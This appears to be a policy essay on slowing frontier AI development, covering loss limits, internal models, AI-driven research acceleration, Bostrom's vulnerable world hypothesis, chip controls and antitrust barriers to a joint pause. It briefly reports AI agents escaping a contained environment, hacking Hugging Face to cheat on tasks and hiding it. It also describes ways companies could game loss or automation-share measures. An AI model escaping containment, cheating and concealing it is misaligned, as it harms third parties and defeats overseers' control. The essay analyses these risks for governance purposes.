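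This would be a limit on level, with a condition for raising the limit, and developers would have to agree on it quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the old speed and would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

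Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is large. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the research organisation Epoch AI puts the first GPT-4o only about 10 points above GPT-3.5, which came out two years earlier.

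The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concludes from OpenAI's graph that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed the entire development of models that reason step by step.

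A limit on pretraining could even make training riskier. Lorica, summarising Kaplan's concerns, says it would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the time to look for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. These models could then probably build even more capable AI without breaking the limit.

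Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. A model that treats the word as a single token has a loss of 1.39, while one that splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 per token, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could make such a set fairly easily.

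Cheating on a loss limit is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would appear incapable by this measure, however capable it was. An auditor would catch that trick immediately but might miss a subtler one, and some honest changes to training would be hard to tell from cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as part of a larger set of rules, because it would slow development somewhat and developers could improve the standard over time.

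### Models that never leave the company

A rule that requires tests before release does not apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use. This gap mattered less when an unreleased model was a product not yet on sale. Now that AI does AI research, a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an unreleased "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several plausible reasons for not releasing it. Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work, thought it too dangerous to release, or worried that it would speed up other developers. Each of these could be a responsible reason to keep a model from the public, but none would stop the company from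 using it to advance the frontier.

Faster research also makes released models a worse guide to how far AI has come. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, outsiders are three months behind at the normal pace of research. If AI doubles that pace, the same delay hides six months' worth of progress at the normal pace, and if AI quadruples it, the delay hides a year's worth.

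A release rule may even free resources for internal research, because chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead. To close the gap, the rule would have to apply as soon as staff begin using a model. Pachocki suggests something similar, asking developers to agree on how to evaluate highly capable models by the time they are first used. Even then, someone outside the company would need to know that the model exists.

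### Whether AI is really speeding up AI research

Anthropic has published the most data on this question. In June 2026 its research institute disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from low single digits in February 2025 (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Fortune (2026) reports that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. DrMBL's *Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Own Code* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of complex, open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of speeding up AI training code, Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast, whereas skilled people typically manage about four times.

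Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because researchers also have to choose what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If coding had taken 60% of their time and AI made it eight times as fast, the same research would take 40% + 60%/8, or 47.5%, of the original time, making it about 2.1 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only 2.5 times as fast until AI could help with the other work.

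METR's estimate is close to this. It studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's work on research and development (R&D). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises these findings and adds that simply extending the trend would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

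Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A METR review of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 had already noted that the company relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

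Sceptics have good reasons to think people overstate the acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with one sudden jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model. The acceleration is clear only when we include internal models. The recent fall in OpenAI's loss may also be misleading. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested its models on only a small amount of text.

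A broader objection is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before the acceleration began on the other three. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, although its tasks are in software engineering.

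METR has since tested models on some tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Choosing a research direction is also open-ended, so AI could take over nearly all the coding while people still made the choices that set the pace of research.

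There is strong evidence that AI is improving faster at programming and mathematics. The estimate that research at Anthropic has doubled in speed is plausible but much less certain, and little public evidence shows that AI can take over the judgement that research needs. These are reasons to doubt forecasts of full automation within a year. They are less reassuring about the safe limit, which AI development might pass long before AI can do every part of a researcher's job. Even if time horizons went back to doubling every 210 days, they would reach a working month in about 18 months.

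Even a modest acceleration can cancel an official slowdown. Suppose a company agrees to halve the staff and computing power it devotes to research, and inspectors confirm that it did. If AI meanwhile doubles what the remaining staff and chips can achieve, the company advances as fast as before.

### Amodei's speed limit

A limit on AI's part in AI research would address this problem. In September 2026, Amodei called for governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and in November turned this into principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A separate principle covers the pace of the frontier as a whole. Although Amodei calls the limit on self-improvement a speed limit, its purpose is to keep AI development below the level at which AI builds better AI with little or no human work.

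The proposal is much narrower than a pause, which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and people could keep using them for medical research. As with mirror life, developers would give up something none of them has yet, though they are much closer to it than the biologists were.

A law would need a way to measure how close a company is to that level. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they divide their computing power. The share of research done by AI is the most relevant of these to the speed limit, but it is easy to misread.

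Suppose that AI does its share of the research almost instantly, so nearly all the time goes to people's share. If AI does 80% of the work, research can go up to five times as fast as without it. At 90% the maximum is 10 times, at 95% 20 times, and at 99% 100 times. Real gains would be smaller, because AI takes time too and experiments need chips. But a law that forbids only full automation could still permit an enormous acceleration, and companies would have a strong incentive to automate right up to that threshold. Raising a threshold from 90% to 95% would double the maximum speed.

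The share also depends on what a company counts. AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code while research went perhaps twice as fast, so the share of code AI wrote was not a measure of how much of the total work it did. If an AI agent proposes an experiment, runs it and writes up the result, and a researcher glances at each step and approves it, the company could report that a person led the work. Adding approvals of this kind would lower AI's official share without slowing the research.

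Lawmakers could limit the acceleration directly, for example by forbidding a company to let AI more than double the speed of its research. But METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so even an investigation with unusual access could not establish whether such a limit had been exceeded. A similar dispute has already begun over Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company seems to have crossed it already. Both sides in such a dispute can cite credible evidence, and the company holds most of the data.

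Pressure to raise the limit would grow for as long as the limit held. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms they were not allowed to use. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, two years of unused discoveries would make the same chips 36 times as effective. A company that broke the limit, or persuaded a government to relax it, could quickly make up much of the lost progress. Rivals would have little time to react, as in Gan's model of a pause between two countries.

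A temporary limit can still be useful. Larsen and colleagues argue that unused progress is harmful on balance only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the delay, and that governments could avoid a rush by lifting the limit gradually. They would also restrict research on better pretraining algorithms, so that less unused progress builds up. This restriction would be harder to enforce than a limit on finished models, because a new algorithm can start as an idea in one researcher's head.

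If any increase depends on reaching a safety milestone, as Pachocki proposes for limits on loss, companies have a reason to invest in reaching it. But Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not specify who would judge whether the milestone had been reached. That could leave the companies to decide for themselves, as the flu researchers did.

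## People and states that accept no limit

A limit on AI research binds only the companies and countries that accept it. Discussions of those that don't often confuse two dangers. One is that criminals, terrorists or hostile states misuse AI models that others built. The other is that a developer outside the agreement builds more capable models while those inside it hold back.

Misuse can do great harm without making AI more capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that Anthropic had warned about. The model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A criminal who did this could hurt many people.

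Misuse affects where the safe limit lies. A capability can be acceptable in a closed model but unacceptable in one that anyone can download. Bad actors can therefore lower the limit, but only a developer can carry AI past it by building a more capable system than any that exists. That takes thousands of advanced chips and people who know how to use them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) covers both dangers in a general theory of technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball mainly through luck.

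Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation here means killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

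He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops people before they act |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | Whichever nuclear power strikes first survives | Global governance |
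| 2b | Very many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution by whoever gets there first |

Misuse of AI by small groups would fall under Bostrom's type 1, and a reckless race to build AI would fall under type 2a. Bostrom illustrates such a race with a hypothetical in which the Manhattan Project's scientists found a 1% chance that a bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom counts this as type 2a even though nobody wants the disaster, because rivalry makes people take the risk. He reserves type 0 for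 bad luck that would strike even a well-coordinated world.

### What Bostrom's remedies would involve

Bostrom argues that halting all technology would be unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Pacing AI is an example.

Changing people's motives would do little against type 1. Suppose that 10,000 people would use a devastating technology, and that the number needed to wreck civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Persuading half of them not to use it would save civilisation in only about 7.5% of cases. Bostrom estimates 5% to 10%. Persuasion is more promising against type 2a, where a change of attitude in one or two powerful states could remove much of the danger.

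The remaining remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings in real time, and officers would step in when it detected something suspicious. If this cost about $140 a person each year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. Building such a system would take years, so starting only once the danger was obvious might be too late.

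Bostrom notes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he does not conclude that governments should build a surveillance system.

Frontier AI development needs large numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors can watch those instead of watching everybody. Inspecting a few hundred data centres is much less intrusive than putting a camera on every person. Inspections would no longer be enough if someone could train a dangerous model on ordinary computers.

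### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and says he has seen no data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg added that nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles and need large support teams. One of Hanson's readers replied that a thief doesn't pay to build the weapon. This point is even stronger for AI, since a stolen model needs much less upkeep than a stolen warhead.

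The missing trend is a good reason not to assume that danger rises steadily, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which requires only one exceptional invention. Hanson also objects that policy made for extreme cases tends to be bad, and that Bostrom neglects new ways in which stronger government might go wrong.

Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that surveillance would be neither necessary nor sufficient to stop an engineered pandemic. Cheap vaccines or protective equipment might work instead, and a government that could watch everyone might not use that power to stop pandemics. Defenders of Bostrom replied that a technology counts as a black ball only if such defences fail. That definition is right, but it makes the argument for surveillance less useful in practice, because nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies meet it. One commenter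 made the stronger point that discovering a defence protects nobody until people have deployed it widely, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Other critics worry about who would hold the power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that protecting humanity could become "the practices of a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that oppression could increase the number of people who want destruction. This is only a hypothesis, since his main illustration is a character in a Chinese novel who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution ruins her life. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and identify the catastrophic ones before anyone invents them. For AI, that would mean working out which capabilities are dangerous before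 anyone trains a model that has them.

### How capability spreads

An open-weight release gives everyone a finished model, including people who could never have trained it. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Other developers can also study the released model and build on it.

A developer can imitate a more capable model whose weights have not been released by training its own model on the other's answers, a method called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that this could weaken American limits on chip sales, because Chinese companies can draw on capabilities that their rivals paid to develop. Distillation is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead, since a model that learns only from another's answers has little to help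 it surpass that model.

Stealing a model's parameters would give the thief all of its capabilities at once, and the most valuable targets would be unreleased models. The thief would still need its own researchers and chips to build the next model. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb gives some idea of how much stolen knowledge helps a capable state. Spies helped the project, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

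Developers can also rent computing power, which lets them train models on chips they cannot buy but gives them no new knowledge. Of these four channels, rented computing is the most useful to a party that wants to go beyond the frontier. Someone who only wants to misuse existing models gains most from open releases.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI has measured the gap between the best models and those that follow them, using its Capabilities Index and some narrower tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

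| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, cyber tests, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
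| Chinese models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because public questions can end up in a model's training data. These comparisons also leave out models that American companies use only internally, so the real gap is larger.

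A lead of a few months matters more when AI improves quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little under half as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

### Why few developers can lead

Catching up with a leading AI model takes much less computation than developing it first. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

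Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $7.19 an hour in November. If each chip carried out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the training run for Kimi K2.5 would take roughly 1.6 million chip-hours and cost about $12 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy almost 13,000 chips for three months and cost about $200 million. The full bill would be much higher, because a developer also has to pay for failed runs, experiments and staff.

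Besides money, the developer needs a supplier of chips, a data centre to house, power and cool them, and people who have trained models at this scale, most of whom already work for its competitors. A wealthy state or a large technology company could manage all of this, but a terrorist group is unlikely to, and would find the work hard to hide.

The number of possible leaders could still grow. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China, each strong enough to affect the economics of AI. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given result, and Chinese chipmakers may reduce the need for American hardware.

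AI agents could also make up for a shortage of experienced staff. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Once open-weight models can do frontier research, anyone will be able to download one to do the work of a research team, and the remaining barrier will be the chips to run it on. It would then be hard to distinguish misuse from independent development.

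### The chip rule of November 2026

American export controls already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, but the companies could still rent the restricted chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to restrict these companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres by requiring licences.

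The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports the likely effects, citing people familiar with the companies' plans. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could delay the release into 2027.

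Longer intervals between releases would let a developer fall further behind even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. A model that is three months behind on release day is nine months behind six months later if the frontier keeps moving at the same speed. If the next model takes a year, the gap grows to 15 months before it narrows again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a possible gap of up to nine months.

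It is too early to know whether this will happen. The sources are anonymous, Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, and Chinese developers have adapted to earlier controls. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times as large. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* is more pessimistic about Chinese developers' prospects, because the U.S. government and American AI companies are restricting chips and distillation at the same time. Distillation had been one way around a shortage of chips, so the two measures together should constrain these developers more than either would alone.

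### Whether slowing down hands the lead to the careless

Critics of pacing often say that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will take the lead. Whether this is true depends on how far ahead the careful developers are and how much the careless ones rely on them.

Suppose the leader is *G* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed, while the follower stays at full speed. The gap then shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, so the follower catches up after *G*/(1 − *s*) months.

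Until then, the follower can copy what the leader has already done. To go further, it must rely on its own research. If a share *d* of its progress came from the leader, its speed without the leader is 1 − *d*, and it can pass the leader only if 1 − *d* is greater than *s*.

| | Leader at three-quarters speed | Leader at half speed | Leader paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower 3 months behind draws level after | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
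| Follower 7 months behind draws level after | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| Follower 14 months behind draws level after | 56 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| Follower can then pass only if its dependence (*d*) is below | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The critics are right that a leader who slows even moderately will soon lose first place if its lead is three months and its follower makes progress independently. With a lead of 14 months, the leader could go at half speed for more than two years before losing first place. A follower that kept getting 81% of its progress from the leader, as it does at first in Gan's scenario, could approach a leader moving at half speed but not overtake it.

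Nobody has measured *d* reliably. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that Z.ai depends significantly on American models, but it also appears able to make advances of its own, judging by the design of GLM-5.4. Dependence would probably fall during a long slowdown, because a company that can no longer copy has more reason to do original research.

A leader that pauses may lose first place, but its pause does not bring AI to the safe limit sooner. Suppose the limit is 9.5 months ahead of the leader, and a follower is seven months behind. If the leader races, it reaches the limit in 9.5 months and the follower reaches it in 16.5. If the leader pauses, an independent follower still needs 16.5 months. A follower that depends on the leader for 80% of its progress needs 54.5 months: seven to draw level, then 47.5 to cover the rest at a fifth of its old speed. Racing therefore does not keep a careless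 rival from reaching the limit, and may help it get there years earlier.

Who gets there first still matters if the winner can prevent others from causing a disaster. Suppose the leader has a 30% chance of causing one if it races and a 10% chance if it takes its time, while a careless follower has a 60% chance. Slowing down is then safer if the chance of being overtaken is below 40%. If taking more time would reduce the leader's risk only to 25%, the chance of being overtaken would have to be below about 14%. People who expect little from extra safety work therefore have a consistent reason to keep racing.

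That calculation favours racing too much if the follower can still cause a disaster. Bostrom points out that caution by the first to arrive helps only if no "onrush of incautious actors" follows, or if someone has made the world safer before they arrive. A leader with a seven-month lead therefore has to use that time to build defences or persuade others to accept a limit. The argument also depends on the leader being the careful one, and every leading company claims to be careful.

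Chip controls can make it safer for the leading American companies to slow down, because they can spend each month the controls add to their lead on safeguards without falling behind. If the companies use the extra months to advance instead, the controls will make them more likely to be the ones that take AI past the safe limit, and won't delay when that happens.

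## Promises between rival AI companies

Chip controls give the leading American companies time to slow down only if none of them uses that time to pull ahead of the others. The first well-known attempt to slow them all at once was an open letter in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

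Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes the failure to pause in 2023 to each company's doubt that the others would follow. That can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei, the head of one leading company, writes that slowing down "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. A developer with that view would have carried on even if every other company had been guaranteed to stop.

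By 2026 Amodei believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the heads of rival companies said they wanted to slow down too. If they don't slow down, that will be much better evidence of a coordination failure than the events of 2023.

### What a promise to slow down needs

A promise between rival AI companies to slow down will last only under four conditions. The companies need a shared definition of slowing down, or each will decide for itself what counts. They need a way to check that the others are complying, because each can make progress on models that outsiders never see. A company that breaks the promise has to lose more than it gains, and the promise itself has to be legal.

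Better checking reduces the penalty needed. The fine of just over 1 point that deterred racing in the prisoner's dilemma is enough only if inspectors catch every breach. If they catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 2 points, and if they catch a tenth, it has to be above 10. In a stag hunt, the companies don't need a penalty, but they still need the definition and the checks to trust one another.

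### From a conditional offer to a plan

In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement. It ended by saying, as Felstead quotes it, that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The institute expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

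A company that offers to restrain its AI development if its rivals do the same gives up nothing until someone builds a way to check whether they comply. A company that prefers joint restraint would make this offer, but so would one that means to keep racing and expects nobody to meet the conditions. The offer is still useful because others can learn from it what they would have to build to test it.

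*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. Its 1,171 signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. This matters in a stag hunt, where a company that fears the danger may race only because it doesn't know that its rivals fear it too. But signatures from a company's staff, even senior staff, don't commit the company to anything.

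The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its swarm of agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Martin, the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and hid what they were doing. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and on 12 September he proposed a plan.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. The second step is the promise to slow down, and Amodei wrote that parts of it would need government support because of legal obstacles.

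ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Musk and Google's leaders also agreed within a day that AI development should slow down. Altman had already raised a voluntary joint pause at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

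### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators have offices, access badges and company laptops. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), evaluators at Anthropic get the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun.

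Placing evaluators inside companies could close a gap that release rules leave open, because the evaluators can learn of models that a company never releases. This part of the plan also best fits the stag hunt, because if evaluators at two companies each confirm that their host is holding back, both have better reason to keep doing so.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a broken promise at an AI company can only publish the finding. Publicity hurts a company that depends on investors, customers and worried staff, but the harm is unlikely to outweigh the gain from a decisive lead.

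The right to publish also has limits in practice, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment showed. After such cuts, a rival has to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it. The rival might do so more readily if the same evaluator worked inside both companies.

Evaluators also need a measure that applies to both companies. Pachocki proposed a limit on loss, but Kaplan replied for Anthropic that there is no common scale because each company measures loss on its own private code (The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026)). Evaluators inside both companies could run one shared test on both sets of models and tell each company only whether the other's loss was below the limit. Until the companies choose a limit, however, evaluators can only check whether each company keeps its own separate promises.

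### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. As Felstead explains, a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could find it illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer.

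Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

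The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger. Felstead assesses the legal risk of the scheme's four versions.

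| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Agreement | The developers have promised one another | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work |
| Legal duty | A law requires it | Largely disappears |

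A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and a penalty for cheating would make a pause effective, but they also increase the legal risk because they help to prove that the companies made an agreement. A pause is legally safest when each company decides alone, although the prisoner's dilemma predicts that such a pause will fail.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter cooperation besides pauses, including joint safety testing, information sharing and pooling resources, even when the benefits are clear. An American exemption would not solve the problem abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that Amodei can ask Washington for a waiver but has nobody to ask in Europe.

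### Altman's view and the lawsuit

Altman disagreed that companies had to wait. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 14 September he welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation to begin the work". OpenAI had begun writing safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable) before training runs it expected to increase capability significantly. Its older safety policies had dealt mainly with the release of finished models.

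Altman is right about steps a company takes alone, such as writing safety cases, admitting evaluators or pausing its own training. These involve no agreement with anyone, so they need no antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But Altman's argument doesn't cover a binding mutual promise to slow down, which a company needs if it will hold back only when its rivals do.

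Four days after Altman's post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in a federal court in California. They allege the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The alleged agreement may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they do not claim that the companies' fears are fake.

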